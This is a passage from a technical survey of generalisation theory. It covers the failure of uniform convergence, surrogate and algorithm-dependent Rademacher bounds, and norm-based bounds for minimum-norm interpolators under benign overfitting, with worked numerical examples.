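which compares the number of examples with the squared length of the noise. In Nagarajan and Kolter's example, the rescaled noise has squared length 8n, so κ is 1/8.

We can see the effect of κ by comparing two unit-length classifiers. The signal classifier μ has margin 1 on every input. The noise classifier points along the sum of the vectors yᵢξᵢ. If D is much larger than n, its margin is about $1/\sqrt\kappa$ on every training point. At κ = 1/8 this is about 2.83, so memorising the noise gives a larger margin than learning the signal.

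The maximum-margin classifier combines signal and noise in the ratio $\sqrt\kappa$ to 1. At κ = 1/8, the signal component is 1/3, the noise component is 0.94 and the margin is 3. One ninth of that margin comes from the signal, the same share as in the earlier worked example (4 out of 36). Nagarajan and Kolter's single pass of gradient descent approaches this classifier as D grows.

On a fresh input, the signal still contributes 1/3, while the noise component contributes only a random amount with standard deviation 0.94s. The classifier therefore does well if s is small. Glasgow and colleagues proved that for any fixed κ > 0 and a large enough ratio D/n, every classifier whose margin is close enough to the maximum has a test error of at most

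$$e^{-\kappa/(36 s^2)} + e^{-n/8}$$

with probability at least $1 - 3e^{-n}$. The constant 36 makes this loose at moderate sizes. With D = 1,000n the formula gives 0.65 for a classifier whose actual error is 0.00004, and it falls to 0.01 only when D reaches about 10,600n.

The second problem needs a neural network. The signal is one of four points, μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. The first two have label +1 and the others −1. This arrangement is known as XOR, and no flat boundary can separate the two classes. The network has one hidden layer with activation max(0, z)^h, and only the incoming weights are trained. Near-maximum-margin networks generalise above the lower threshold, which is $2^{1+2/h} - 4$ in this problem.

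| Problem | Near-maximum-margin models generalise above κ = | One-sided uniform convergence fails below κ = |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1 |
| XOR, h = 1.5 | 1.04 | 4 |
| XOR, h = 1 (ordinary ReLU) | 4 | 4 |

When κ is between the two thresholds, models generalise although uniform convergence fails. Below the lower threshold in the XOR problem, some near-maximum-margin network does no better than guessing. For the ordinary ReLU the thresholds coincide, so the result gives no range of κ in which such a network generalises although uniform convergence fails. All the theorems also require D to be at least a constant multiple of n, and Glasgow and colleagues leave open what happens when D is close to n.

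### An error in the harmful direction

Nagarajan and Kolter construct their bad sample by reversing the noise and keeping the signal. Glasgow and colleagues instead reverse the signal in every input of a training sample S and keep the noise and the labels. The new sample S′ is a typical draw from the opposite distribution, in which −μ is the correct direction.

Training on S′ gives a classifier with the same noise weights as training on S but reversed signal weights. In the units of the earlier example, its margin on the points of S is 32 − 4 = 28, so it classifies all of S correctly. On fresh inputs from the original distribution, its margin is about −4, so its test error is 0.99996. A one-sided bound has to cover this combination of zero training error and near-total test error.

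H contains this classifier with probability at least 3/4, because S′ is a typical sample from a distribution in the family. The bound must also hold on S with probability at least 3/4. Both therefore happen with probability at least 1/2, and in that case the bound must be at least 0.99996. The same calculation explains the threshold at κ = 1, because the reversed classifier fits S only if the noise contributes more to its margin than the signal takes away, which requires κ < 1.

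Glasgow and colleagues argue that it is fair to ask for a bound that covers a family of distributions, because someone who designs a bound usually knows only the kind of problem, for example that the classes are linearly separable. Their proof requires only that the designer be unsure between two distributions, μ and −μ, where the second is the first with every label reversed. A designer who could rule out the second would already know almost all of the answer.

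Norm-based bounds meet the condition automatically. Reversing the signal weights doesn't change the length of the weight vector, so any class that limits only this length contains both the good classifier and the reversed one.

The requirement leaves an exception for classes that depend on the sample S, because it covers only an H fixed before anyone sees the data. The reversed classifier's margin on S is only 28/36, or 78 per cent, of the maximum, so a class that admits only classifiers with nearly the maximum margin on S would exclude it. The positive theorem of Glasgow and colleagues bounds the test error of all members of such a class at once. They describe their result as not based on uniform convergence, but one could equally describe it as one-sided uniform convergence over a sample-dependent class, which *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* treats as a weaker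 notion.

### Why half the maximum margin is not enough

Only classifiers with margins very close to the maximum can be admitted. A classifier made of noise alone reaches $1/\sqrt{1+\kappa}$ of the maximum margin, or 94 per cent at κ = 1/8, and does no better than chance on fresh inputs. Glasgow and colleagues state that a classifier with half the maximum margin "may fail terribly", and in this example a classifier with 78 per cent of the maximum margin gets nearly every fresh input wrong.

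Classical margin bounds cannot reproduce such an abrupt change because they have the form $G/\gamma^p$, where γ is the margin of a unit-length classifier, p is usually 1 or 2, and G does not depend on the classifier. The reversed classifier has 78 per cent of the maximum margin and a gap of nearly 1, so the bound at that margin must be at least nearly 1. At the maximum margin, the bound is $0.78^p$ times as large, which is at least about 0.78 for p = 1 and 0.60 for p = 2, whereas the actual error is 0.00004. To match that error, p would have to be about 40.

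The formal theorem shows that, for every fixed whole number p, such a bound is at least a constant on the maximum-margin classifier itself for about half of all samples. The corresponding theorem for the XOR network requires the class to contain all near-maximum-margin networks, not only the one that training returned.

Avoiding uniform convergence does not by itself solve this problem. The leave-one-out guarantee for support vector machines, which covers only the classifier the SVM outputs, is R²/(γ²n). For the linear example with large D, it equals 32/36, or 0.89. It is valid, but it depends on the same power of the margin and is as uninformative here as the classical bounds.

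Glasgow and colleagues' alternative theorem applies only to neural networks whose margin is nearly the largest possible, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find one. They list the solutions that gradient descent does find as an open question.

### Moving the bound to a simpler predictor

Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy first posted *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* in 2019 as a direct response to the counterexample. They apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a second predictor Q that resembles the trained model $\hat h$ but depends less on the details of the sample. The surrogate may be random, in which case its error is an average over its possible versions. For any choice of Q with finite expected errors,

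$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat h) - \hat L(\hat h)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat h) - L(Q)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L(Q) - \hat L(Q)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat L(Q) - \hat L(\hat h)\big].$$

The first term compares the two predictors on fresh data, the second is the surrogate's own generalisation gap, and the third compares the two on the training data. Only the second term needs uniform convergence, over a class that contains the surrogates but need not contain any trained model.

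We can test this on Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier by using the signal weights alone as the surrogate. This surrogate makes no errors on training or fresh data, so the second and third terms are zero. The whole gap is therefore the first term, 0.00004. The earlier calculation of that number did not use a uniform bound.

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem prevents anyone from using two-sided uniform convergence to extend a good bound for this simplified classifier to the original one. They remarked that it rules out any such extension, but the decomposition provides one by controlling the remaining difference in another way.

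Negrea and colleagues also give a general recipe for surrogates. One discards part of the information in the training set, redraws the discarded part at random from its conditional distribution, and retrains. The surrogate is the average over all such redraws. Since a redrawn training set is as typical as the original, the average test errors of the surrogate and the trained model are equal, and the first term vanishes. For an interpolator, what remains is

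$$\mathbb{E}\,L(\hat h) = \mathbb{E}\,\hat L(Q) + \mathbb{E}\big[L(Q) - \hat L(Q)\big].$$

A useful surrogate in this recipe has to discard something but not everything, because both extremes are circular. If we discard nothing, Q is the trained model and its gap is the original gap. If we discard everything, Q no longer depends on the sample and its gap is zero on average, but its training error then equals the test error we wanted to bound.

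### How much does uniform convergence explain in their example?

Negrea and colleagues illustrate the recipe with a discrete version of Nagarajan and Kolter's artificial learner. The inputs are random strings of p bits, and the label indicates whether at most half of the bits are ones. The learner returns a classifier that labels every string correctly except those that are not in the training set but whose opposites, with every bit flipped, are.

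With p = 40 and n = 1,000, at most 1,000 of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible strings get the wrong label, so the test error is below one in a billion. The training error is zero. The opposites of a training set form another typical training set, and the learner gets nearly all of them wrong. The expected two-sided deviation is therefore at least 1 − n(n + 1)/2^{p+1}, or 0.9999995.

The surrogate redraws the first k bits of every training string. It errs on the opposite of a training string only when all k new bits match the originals, which has probability $2^{-k}$. Redrawing 20 bits reduces the error on the bad sample from 1 to about one in a million and leaves the average error on fresh strings unchanged.

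The surrogates now satisfy uniform convergence. Each one depends on the remaining p − k bits of n strings, so there are at most $2^{(p-k)n}$ of them, and each has a loss of at most $n/2^k$ on any string. Massart's lemma balances the large number of surrogates against their small losses, and the final bound on the learner's expected gap is

$$\frac{n-1}{2^p} + \frac{2\sqrt{\ln 2}\,\sqrt{n\,\big((p-k)n+1\big)}}{2^k}.$$

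The first term bounds the surrogate's training error, and the second comes from uniform convergence.

| Bits discarded (of 40) | Surrogate's training error | Uniform convergence term |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9\times10^{-10}$ | 8.9 |
| 20 | $9\times10^{-10}$ | 0.007 |
| 30 | $9\times10^{-10}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ |
| 40 | $9\times10^{-10}$ | $5\times10^{-11}$ |

The bound is informative when 20 bits are discarded, but every two-sided uniform bound for the original learner is vacuous. The defence succeeds in the sense that the trained model's generalisation follows from uniform convergence over some class.

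However, uniform convergence contributes little to the explanation. The surrogate's training error accounts for nearly all of the learner's test error, and we calculate it by counting the strings that the learner gets wrong. The same count bounds the learner's test error without a surrogate. The bound also improves as k grows, so it is best at k = 40, where the surrogate has discarded everything and the argument is circular. Negrea and colleagues describe their method modestly, as separating the part of the explanation that uniform convergence supplies from the rest.

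They apply the method to one other problem, linear regression with noisy labels, where the surrogate is the solution fitted to noise-free labels. To apply it to a trained deep network, one would have to find a surrogate from a simple class and prove that it behaves like the network on both training and fresh data. In their work on the two spheres, Bachmann and colleagues chose to analyse the trained model itself, because only then could their findings reveal a deeper problem in neural architectures.

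### A class built from two samples

Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity*, keep the trained model and change the class. They take the training sample S₊ of $n$ examples and an independent ghost sample S₋ of the same size. Choosing the i-th example from either S₊ or S₋ for each position i gives up to $2^n$ mixed training sets. The class $\hat\Theta$ consists of the models that the algorithm returns on these mixed sets.

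The algorithm-dependent Rademacher complexity is the ordinary empirical complexity of this class's losses on S₊. It controls the expected gap with the usual factor of 2:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\hat h) - \hat L(\hat h)\big] \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Rad}_{S_+}(\ell\circ\hat\Theta).$$

The proof reorders the standard symmetrisation argument, which starts by replacing the trained model with the worst model in the class. Sachs and colleagues first introduce the ghost sample and the random swaps, and then take the worst model, so they need to consider only the models that some pattern of swaps could produce. Since $\hat\Theta$ is a subset of the models that the algorithm could return, its complexity is never larger than that of the full class on the same sample.

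The 2019 theorem does not cover this bound, because it assumes one class for all samples. In the 40-bit example, a model in $\hat\Theta$ errs only on the opposites of its own training strings. Every model in $\hat\Theta$ therefore classifies all of S₊ correctly unless two of the 2,000 strings in S₊ and S₋ are opposites, which has a probability of less than two in a million. The expected complexity is then below $2\times10^{-6}$, and the bound on the expected gap is below $4\times10^{-6}$. $\hat\Theta$ almost never includes the model trained on the opposites of S₊, which is in the class of all possible outputs.

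In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear problem, the estimate depends on the noise dimension D. The noise vectors of the 2n points are nearly perpendicular, which limits how many margins a choice of swaps can push below zero at once. By standard estimates for Gaussian matrices, the fraction of points in S₊ with negative margins is at most about 512n/D. With D = 100,000n, the complexity is at most about 0.005 and the bound is about 0.01. With D = 1,000n, as in the earlier worked example, this estimate gives a vacuous bound.

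Sachs and colleagues also prove a version that holds with high probability. For losses between 0 and 1, it reads

$$L(\hat h) - \hat L(\hat h) \le 4\,\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{S_-,S_+}\mathrm{Rad}_{S_+}(\ell\circ\hat\Theta) + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The essential supremum is the largest value of the complexity over all pairs of samples, ignoring sets of pairs with probability zero. It is needed because a small change in the data might greatly change the trained model, and McDiarmid's inequality would then not apply to the model's gap.

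This change brings the counterexample back. Suppose S₋ consists of the opposites of S₊. A model trained on a mixed set then gets each string in S₊ right if it is a training string and wrong if it is the opposite of one. Every possible pattern of errors comes from some choice of swaps, so the complexity is 1/2 and the bound is at least 2. Such a pair of samples has probability $2^{-40{,}000}$, which is not zero, so the essential supremum includes it. In the linear problem, a ghost sample close enough to the noise-reversed twins has the same effect.

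The bound on the average gap can still give a high-probability guarantee for a learner that always has zero training error. Its gap equals its test error, which cannot be negative, so Markov's inequality applies. In the 40-bit example, the test error exceeds 0.00008 with probability at most 5 per cent. The resulting bound has a factor of 1/δ instead of a logarithm of 1/δ.

Sachs and colleagues show that the complexity can be bounded on every pair of samples for some algorithms, such as SGD on strongly convex and smooth losses. Each step of SGD then shrinks the distance between any two weight vectors by a factor q below 1, so two runs that share their last steps end at almost the same point, even if their earlier steps differed. If the last m steps determine the result to the required accuracy, there are only about $2^m$ distinguishable outputs, however many weights the model has. For weights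 in a set of diameter 1, m is about $\ln(2n)/\ln(1/q)$.

With n = 10,000, the bound on the gap at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.38 for q = 0.9 (m = 94) and exceeds 1 for q = 0.99 (m = 986). This theorem does not apply to deep networks, because their losses are not strongly convex. The same paper recovers known rates for classes of finite VC dimension and for algorithms whose output depends on a few training examples. It also gives bounds based on a fractal dimension of the set of outputs. These avoid a term in earlier bounds that measured how much information the trained weights carry about the data and could be infinite.

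The paper contains no experiments. Evaluating the complexity of a real network directly would require finding the worst of up to $2^n$ trained networks for each draw of the signs. A practical bound therefore needs a structural reason why swapping examples changes the network's predictions only slightly, such as the contraction for strongly convex losses.

### Complexity of an optimiser's next step

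Rana, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in the Right Directions*, introduced an "algorithmically adjusted" Rademacher complexity. Despite the similar name, it measures a different quantity. They hold the current weights and the optimiser's stored state fixed and consider the set U of updates that the optimiser might make after seeing the next batch of B examples. Their complexity is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{u\in U}\left|\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^B\varepsilon_i\,\langle\xi(Z_i),u\rangle\right|,$$

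where the εᵢ are random signs and ξ(Zᵢ) is the difference between the gradient on one example and the average gradient. It is large if the errors in the gradient can line up with an update that the optimiser might choose.

The batch gives an estimate of how fast the loss changes along the chosen update, and the expected error of that estimate is at most twice this complexity. Rana and colleagues combine this bound with an assumption about the curvature of the loss to derive a lower bound on how much one step reduces the population loss. The theorem requires examples that were not used to choose the current weights. If the batches come from a fixed training set, the theorem instead bounds the reduction in training loss.

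The 2019 result does not undermine this bound, because the bound does not limit the gap between a trained model's training and test error. For the same reason, the bound cannot explain why that gap is small. A model can memorise random labels over a long series of steps that each reduce the training loss.

To compare optimisers, Rana and colleagues ran SGD and Adam 1,024 times in each of six settings, using a three-weight network on a regression problem with four possible data points. The optimiser with the lower average complexity also had the lower average loss at 86.5 to 98.4 per cent of the steps, depending on the setting. The researchers had picked these settings in preliminary runs partly because the optimisers' rankings by complexity and by loss agreed late in training, so the agreement is weak evidence for other settings.

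Rana and colleagues also fine-tuned 16 million weights added to Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion weights. Every ten steps, they used a heuristic based on the complexity to choose between the SGD and Adam updates. After 100 updates, the average loss over five runs was 1.087 with the heuristic, 1.167 with Adam and 1.294 with SGD. Each choice required at least 256 extra evaluations of the model on single sequences, while training used only ten sequences between choices. They state that they measured loss on the sequences used in these experiments and established no guarantee for the population.

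## Can weight norms explain minimum-norm linear models that fit noise?

Linear models that fit the training data perfectly and have a small weight norm form a sample-dependent class that is simple enough to analyse exactly. Noisy labels make this class a hard test for norm-based bounds, because a model that fits the data perfectly (an interpolator) also fits the noise, so its weights are large and its generalisation gap cannot shrink to zero. Yet in some linear problems, the minimum-norm interpolator predicts almost as well as any predictor could, which is known as benign overfitting. The claim that norm-based bounds are tight for minimum-norm linear models depends on benign overfitting.

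The problem is linear regression. Each label is y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ plus independent noise with mean 0 and variance σ². In this section L(w) is the expected squared error of w on a fresh example, and $\hat L(w)$ is its average squared error on the training set. The true weights w\* have error σ², and no predictor does better. With more features than examples, the minimum-norm interpolator is

$$\hat w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} Y,$$

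where the rows of X are the training inputs and Y lists the labels. Overfitting is benign if L(ŵ) approaches σ² as n grows.

### Where the noise goes

In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro consider a simple case in which each input has a few signal features of variance 1 and a very large number of "junk" features, which have no effect on the label. The junk features have equal variances that sum to T.

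With enough junk features, the junk parts of any two inputs are almost perpendicular, and each has a squared length close to T. Suppose the signal weights leave an error eᵢ on training example i. Adding eᵢ/T times that example's junk part to the weights removes the error, barely changes the predictions on other training examples, and adds eᵢ²/T to the squared norm. These corrections also barely change the prediction on a new input, because its junk part is almost perpendicular to those of the training examples.

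The minimum-norm interpolator's signal weights therefore minimise their squared norm plus Σeᵢ²/T. This is ridge regression, the standard method of penalising large weights, with penalty T. The signal weights approach w\* if T grows more slowly than n.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens for a general covariance matrix Σ. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions. After the k largest are set aside, two "effective ranks" count the remaining directions:

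$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If the remaining variances are all equal, both ranks are simply the number of directions left. If a few dominate, both are smaller. Let k\* be the smallest k for which $r_k$ is at least bn, where b is a universal constant. The covariance is benign if three ratios tend to zero:

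$$\frac{r_0}{n} \to 0, \qquad \frac{k^*}{n}\to 0, \qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}} \to 0.$$

The first condition requires the total variance to be small enough for the interpolator to recover the signal. The second limits the number of strong directions, because fitting noise along them does as much harm as in ordinary regression. The third requires far more weak directions than examples, so that the noise can spread over them. With one signal feature, 20,000 junk features, T = 20 and n = 200, the ratios are about 0.105, 0.005 and 0.01, provided b is at most 100.

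Bartlett and colleagues proved that label noise adds an expected error of at least a constant times σ²(k\*/n + n/R_{k\*}), and gave an upper bound of the same form. The last two conditions are therefore necessary, and they also form part of a sufficient set. They are hard to satisfy for a fixed covariance in infinitely many dimensions. If the k-th eigenvalue is $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, overfitting is benign only for α = 1 and β > 1. Benign cases are much easier to find when the number of features is finite and grows faster than n.

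### Why the norm ball fails

The corrections for noise make the weights long. In the junk-feature problem, ‖ŵ‖² is about σ²n/T, while a typical input has a squared length of about T. The usual estimate for the Rademacher complexity of linear functions, with B = ‖ŵ‖, is then

$$\frac{B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}}{\sqrt n} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 n}{T}}\sqrt{T} = \sigma.$$

The Rademacher complexity stays near σ however large the sample size n is. The contraction lemma multiplies it by the largest slope of the loss, but the slope of squared error is unbounded. Zhou and colleagues bound the slope using the largest label and prediction that are likely to occur, but both grow without limit as n increases, so the resulting generalization bound diverges.

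A better proof would not help, because they showed that the expected largest gap between L(w) and $\hat L(w)$ over the ball ‖w‖ ≤ ‖ŵ‖ itself tends to infinity. The sample covariance differs from the true covariance by about $\sqrt{T/n}$ in some direction, so a weight vector of squared length σ²n/T in that direction has a gap of order $\sigma^2\sqrt{n/T}$. They proved divergence for the absolute gap and expect the one-sided gap to diverge as well.

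Nagarajan and Kolter's twin-sample argument also rules out smaller fixed classes. Here the twin keeps the labels but flips the sign of the junk features. The interpolator trained on the twin predicts each original noise term with the wrong sign, so its error is about (2σ)² = 4σ² on the original sample but about σ² on fresh data. Any two-sided bound over a fixed class of typical outputs must therefore be at least 3σ². This holds for many interpolation methods besides the minimum-norm one. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* has a related lemma for general covariances that rules out any such bound of 1.5σ² or less for the minimum-norm interpolator.

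Negrea and colleagues again use a surrogate, here the minimum-norm solution for the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. The possible surrogates satisfy uniform convergence when the covariance is benign. (The first version of the theorem assumed slightly less, but Alexander Tsigler found an error in it.) Uniform convergence then shows that the interpolator recovers the signal. The surrogate argument does not show that the fitted noise does little harm, which is the most surprising part of benign overfitting. That result comes from a separate calculation, taken from the work of Bartlett and colleagues.

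### Keeping only the interpolators

The weight vectors that spoil the norm ball don't fit the training data. The twin's interpolator, for example, has a training error of 4σ² on the original sample. Zhou and colleagues therefore considered only weights with both a small norm and zero training error. This class depends on the sample, but textbooks have long used the same restriction for problems without noise. In the junk-feature problem they found the exact limit of its worst error: for any fixed α ≥ 1,

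$$\sup_{\|w\|\le \alpha\|\hat w\|,\ \hat L(w)=0} L(w) \;\to\; \alpha^2\sigma^2.$$

At α = 1 the class contains only ŵ, so the statement is trivial unless one can calculate the limit from the norm. For larger α it also covers other interpolators. For example, an interpolator with a norm 10 per cent above the minimum has an error of at most about 1.21σ², whichever algorithm found it.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to all covariances, for Gaussian inputs. If B is at least ‖w\*‖, then with high probability every interpolator of norm at most B satisfies

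$$L(w) \le (1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{n},$$

where Tr(Σ), the trace, is the sum of the eigenvalues and equals the mean squared length of an input. The correction γ shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$.

The proof starts from v = Σ^{1/2}(w − w\*), which makes L(w) equal to ‖v‖² + σ². Interpolation requires Zv = ξ, where Z is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries and ξ is the vector of noise terms. A theorem of Yehoram Gordon's allows one to replace the matrix with two Gaussian vectors, G with n entries and H with one entry per feature. The requirement becomes

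$$\big\|\,G\|v\| - \xi\,\big\| \le \langle H, v\rangle.$$

Since G and ξ are independent, the left side is close to $\sqrt{n(\|v\|^2+\sigma^2)}$, which is $\sqrt{nL(w)}$. The right side is at most $B\,\|\Sigma^{1/2}H\|$, or about $B\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$, plus a small term that involves w\*. Squaring both sides and dividing by n gives the bound.

For Gaussian inputs, the expected Rademacher complexity of the norm ball is exactly $B\,\mathbb{E}\|\Sigma^{1/2}H\|/\sqrt n$. The leading term of the new bound is therefore the square of this complexity, up to a small correction. This complexity gives a useless bound over the whole ball but an accurate one when the class contains only interpolators.

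### The product tends to σ²

To finish the argument, one needs the norm of ŵ. Koehler and colleagues split the covariance into a part Σ₁ with a few strong directions and a part Σ₂ with the many weak ones, and proved that

$$\|\hat w\| \le \|w^*\| + \sqrt{1+\epsilon}\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)}}.$$

The second term is the cost of fitting the noise. A sharper version of the error bound uses Tr(Σ₂) in place of Tr(Σ), and putting the norm into it gives

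$$L(\hat w) \le (1+\gamma)(1+\epsilon)\left(\sigma + \|w^*\|\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_2)}{n}}\right)^2.$$

The factor n/Tr(Σ₂) from the squared norm cancels the factor Tr(Σ₂)/n in the bound, which leaves σ². The bound converges to exactly σ² if the number of strong directions divided by n, the term with w\*, and n divided by the effective rank of Σ₂ all tend to zero. These conditions cover every benign case of Bartlett and colleagues and a few more. A norm-based argument therefore recovers their consistency result, although the rate of convergence it gives is sometimes slower.

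Koehler and colleagues give an example with n = 200, noise variance σ² = 1/2, and one signal feature with weight 0.71. They vary the number of other features and plot the average of ‖ŵ‖²Tr(Σ)/n over 400 trials next to the actual error. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

The table shows the same signal and noise in the limit of infinitely many junk features. The first row has n = 200 and T = 20, and T grows in proportion to √n in the other rows.

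| n | Junk variance T | ‖ŵ‖² | ‖ŵ‖²Tr(Σ)/n | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 5.4 | 0.570 | 0.506 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 50.5 | 0.5075 | 0.5001 |
| 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 500.5 | 0.5007 | 0.500001 |

The squared norm grows almost a hundredfold down the table, but the bound falls towards 0.5 because the norm grows more slowly than n. The bound is within 13 per cent of the error at n = 200 and within 0.2 per cent at n = 2,000,000.

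The bound is much less accurate for the excess error, the part above σ². In the first row, the excess is 0.006 and the bound on it is 0.07. The ratio of the bound to the excess rises from 11 in that row to about 1,000 in the last, so the bound is of little use for estimating how quickly the interpolator approaches the best possible error.

### Why the constant has to be 1

In most learning problems a constant factor matters little, because a bound that shrinks to zero still does so when multiplied by 100. Here the bound tends to σ² instead of zero as the amount of data grows, so a factor of 2 would make it tend to 2σ². In the example, 2σ² is 1, which is the error of always predicting zero.

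An earlier bound by Srebro and others has the same form and covers much more general data, but its proof only shows that the constant is at most 200,000 times a power of log n. Belkin, Ma and Mandal pointed out in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (2018) that any useful bound for interpolators of noisy data would need tight constants, and they knew of no such bound. In a 2019 talk, Belkin said of such bounds that there was "no reason they should exist". The theorem for Gaussian data is a counterexample to that prediction.

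The theorem reaches the exact constant only in the limit. At finite n, it includes a correction factor whose constant could be as large as 66. With that value and one strong direction, the theorem applies at 95 per cent confidence only with more than 32,000 examples. At n = 200, the formula approximates the error well but is not a proven guarantee.

### Other norms and other distributions

Koehler and colleagues prove similar bounds for other norms. For the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values, they show that the minimum-norm interpolator can also approach error σ² if the number of Gaussian junk features grows faster than exponentially in n. Their proofs depend on Gaussian inputs, but they expected a version of the Euclidean bound to hold more widely.

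Benign overfitting extends to more settings when only the minimum-norm interpolator is considered. Bartlett and colleagues had already proved it for the Euclidean norm with light-tailed, possibly non-Gaussian inputs whose components along different directions are independent. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, prove it for light-tailed inputs with independent features and every $\ell_p$ norm with p > 1. Other norms matter because optimisers such as Adam can favour solutions that are small in a norm other than the Euclidean one. Their result requires the number of noise-fitting features to far exceed n, the number of examples, when p is 2 or more. When p is below 2, it must far exceed a power of n that grows as p approaches 1. With 200 examples and p = 1.1, it must be well above four trillion.

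The result fails at p = 1. Barzilai and Shamir let every noise-fitting feature take only the values s and −s. With more than 2n·2ⁿ features, every pattern of n signs probably appears among the columns of the training data. The smallest ℓ₁ norm needed to correct a list of training errors is then the largest error divided by s. Minimizing the total norm therefore favors a signal weight that reduces the largest error instead of the average one, so a few extreme noise terms determine that weight. For a suitable noise distribution, the interpolator's excess error is at least σ² ln n/9 with probability at least 1/5. With Gaussian features of the same variances, the excess error would tend to zero.

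This example shows that variances alone do not determine whether overfitting is benign. It does not show that Rademacher complexity misses the problem. The complexity of the smallest ℓ₁ ball containing an interpolator is at least as large as the largest corrected error, so its square also grows with ln n. Barzilai and Shamir analyse only minimum-norm interpolators, so their positive results do not extend the Gaussian guarantee for all low-norm interpolators.

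### Bounds that use only the model and n

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, studied bounds on excess error that depend only on the learned weights, $n$ and the confidence level, hold for all distributions with light enough tails, and do not get much worse when the sample size doubles. They proved that, for any such bound and most sample sizes, there are Gaussian problems where the actual excess error is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$ but the bound stays above a constant on at least half of all samples.

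The proof compares two data sources that lead to the same learned weights. The first has Gaussian inputs, which never repeat. The second draws its inputs from a fixed set of 2n samples from the same Gaussian distribution, with fresh label noise on each draw. About 1.39n draws from the second source contain n distinct inputs on average.

When an input repeats, the least-norm solution fits the average of its labels, so it behaves as if it had been trained on about n distinct examples from the Gaussian problem, with the label noise adjusted for the averaging. But under the second source, the training inputs recur at test time. About 35 per cent of the 2n possible inputs appear exactly once in training. The model has memorised one noisy label for each of these, which adds σ² to its expected error when the input recurs. Its average excess error is therefore at least 0.35σ², and a bound that cannot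 distinguish the two sources must allow a similar excess for both.

Koehler and colleagues reply that this class of bounds leaves out the training error, whereas their own theorem assumes it is zero. The construction supports their reply, because repeated inputs usually have conflicting labels, which no model can fit at once. The average training error is therefore about 0.28σ² under the second source, compared with zero under the Gaussian source. Koehler and colleagues also note that their theorem bounds L(w) rather than the excess over an unknown σ². The two results are compatible, but Bartlett and Long show that the norm of the weights and the sample size are not enough without either the training error or an assumption about the data.

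### Looseness in random-feature models

Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, tested the idea on a model closer to a neural network, with one hidden layer of fixed random weights and trained output weights. They derived formulas for three quantities as the input dimension d, the number of hidden units and n grow together, and used them to get the approximate rates below for very wide networks. The squared radius of each norm ball is slightly larger than the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolator, for example 1.5 times as large.

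| Quantity | With label noise | Without label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm of the interpolator | grows as n/d | constant |
| Largest gap in the norm ball | grows as $(n/d)^{1/2}$ | falls as $(n/d)^{-1/2}$ |
| Largest error among interpolators in the ball | constant | falls as $(n/d)^{-1}$ |
| Excess error of the minimum-norm interpolator | falls as $(n/d)^{-1}$ | falls as $(n/d)^{-2}$ |

With noise, restricting the class to interpolators makes a diverging bound finite, but the bound remains above the noise level by a constant, while the actual error approaches the noise level. Without noise, 100 times as much data reduces the bound by a factor of 100 and the error by a factor of 10,000.

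Koehler and colleagues answer that a fixed amount of extra norm should cause a fixed amount of extra error, as it does in the linear problem. If the same rule holds here, a ball with 1.5 times the minimum squared norm contains interpolators with an error of 1.5 times the noise variance. The gap might disappear as the ball shrinks towards the minimum norm, which would make the bound consistent, but choosing a ball that small requires a precise formula for the norm. As the network gets wider, all three error measures fall towards their limits at the same rate, so in this respect the bounds follow the error correctly.

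### Kernels in a fixed number of dimensions

The Gaussian theorem requires the number of weak directions to grow faster than n. Belkin and colleagues studied kernel methods, where the input dimension is fixed and the kernel determines the directions. They proved that for smooth kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel, the norm of any model that fits noisy labels with a small margin must grow almost exponentially with the amount of data. Inputs have length 1 in a Gaussian kernel's feature space, so B²Tr(Σ)/n equals B²/n, which diverges as n grows. Most other bounds that depend on a power of the norm also diverge.

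In their experiments on six real and two synthetic data sets, kernel models that fit the training labels perfectly still predicted well. With added label noise, the models' test accuracy stayed close to the best that the noise allowed. Norm-based bounds do not explain these results.

This objection is strongest for smooth kernels on low-dimensional data. Yang and colleagues describe a lower bound on the norm that grows exponentially in $n^{1/d}$, where n is the number of examples and d is the input dimension. For 10,000 examples, $n^{1/d}$ is 100 in two dimensions but only 1.01 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. In high dimensions, the bound therefore allows interpolators with moderate norms, and Yang and colleagues found that the squared norm grows only linearly in their high-dimensional limit.

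### When the SVM is the minimum-norm interpolator

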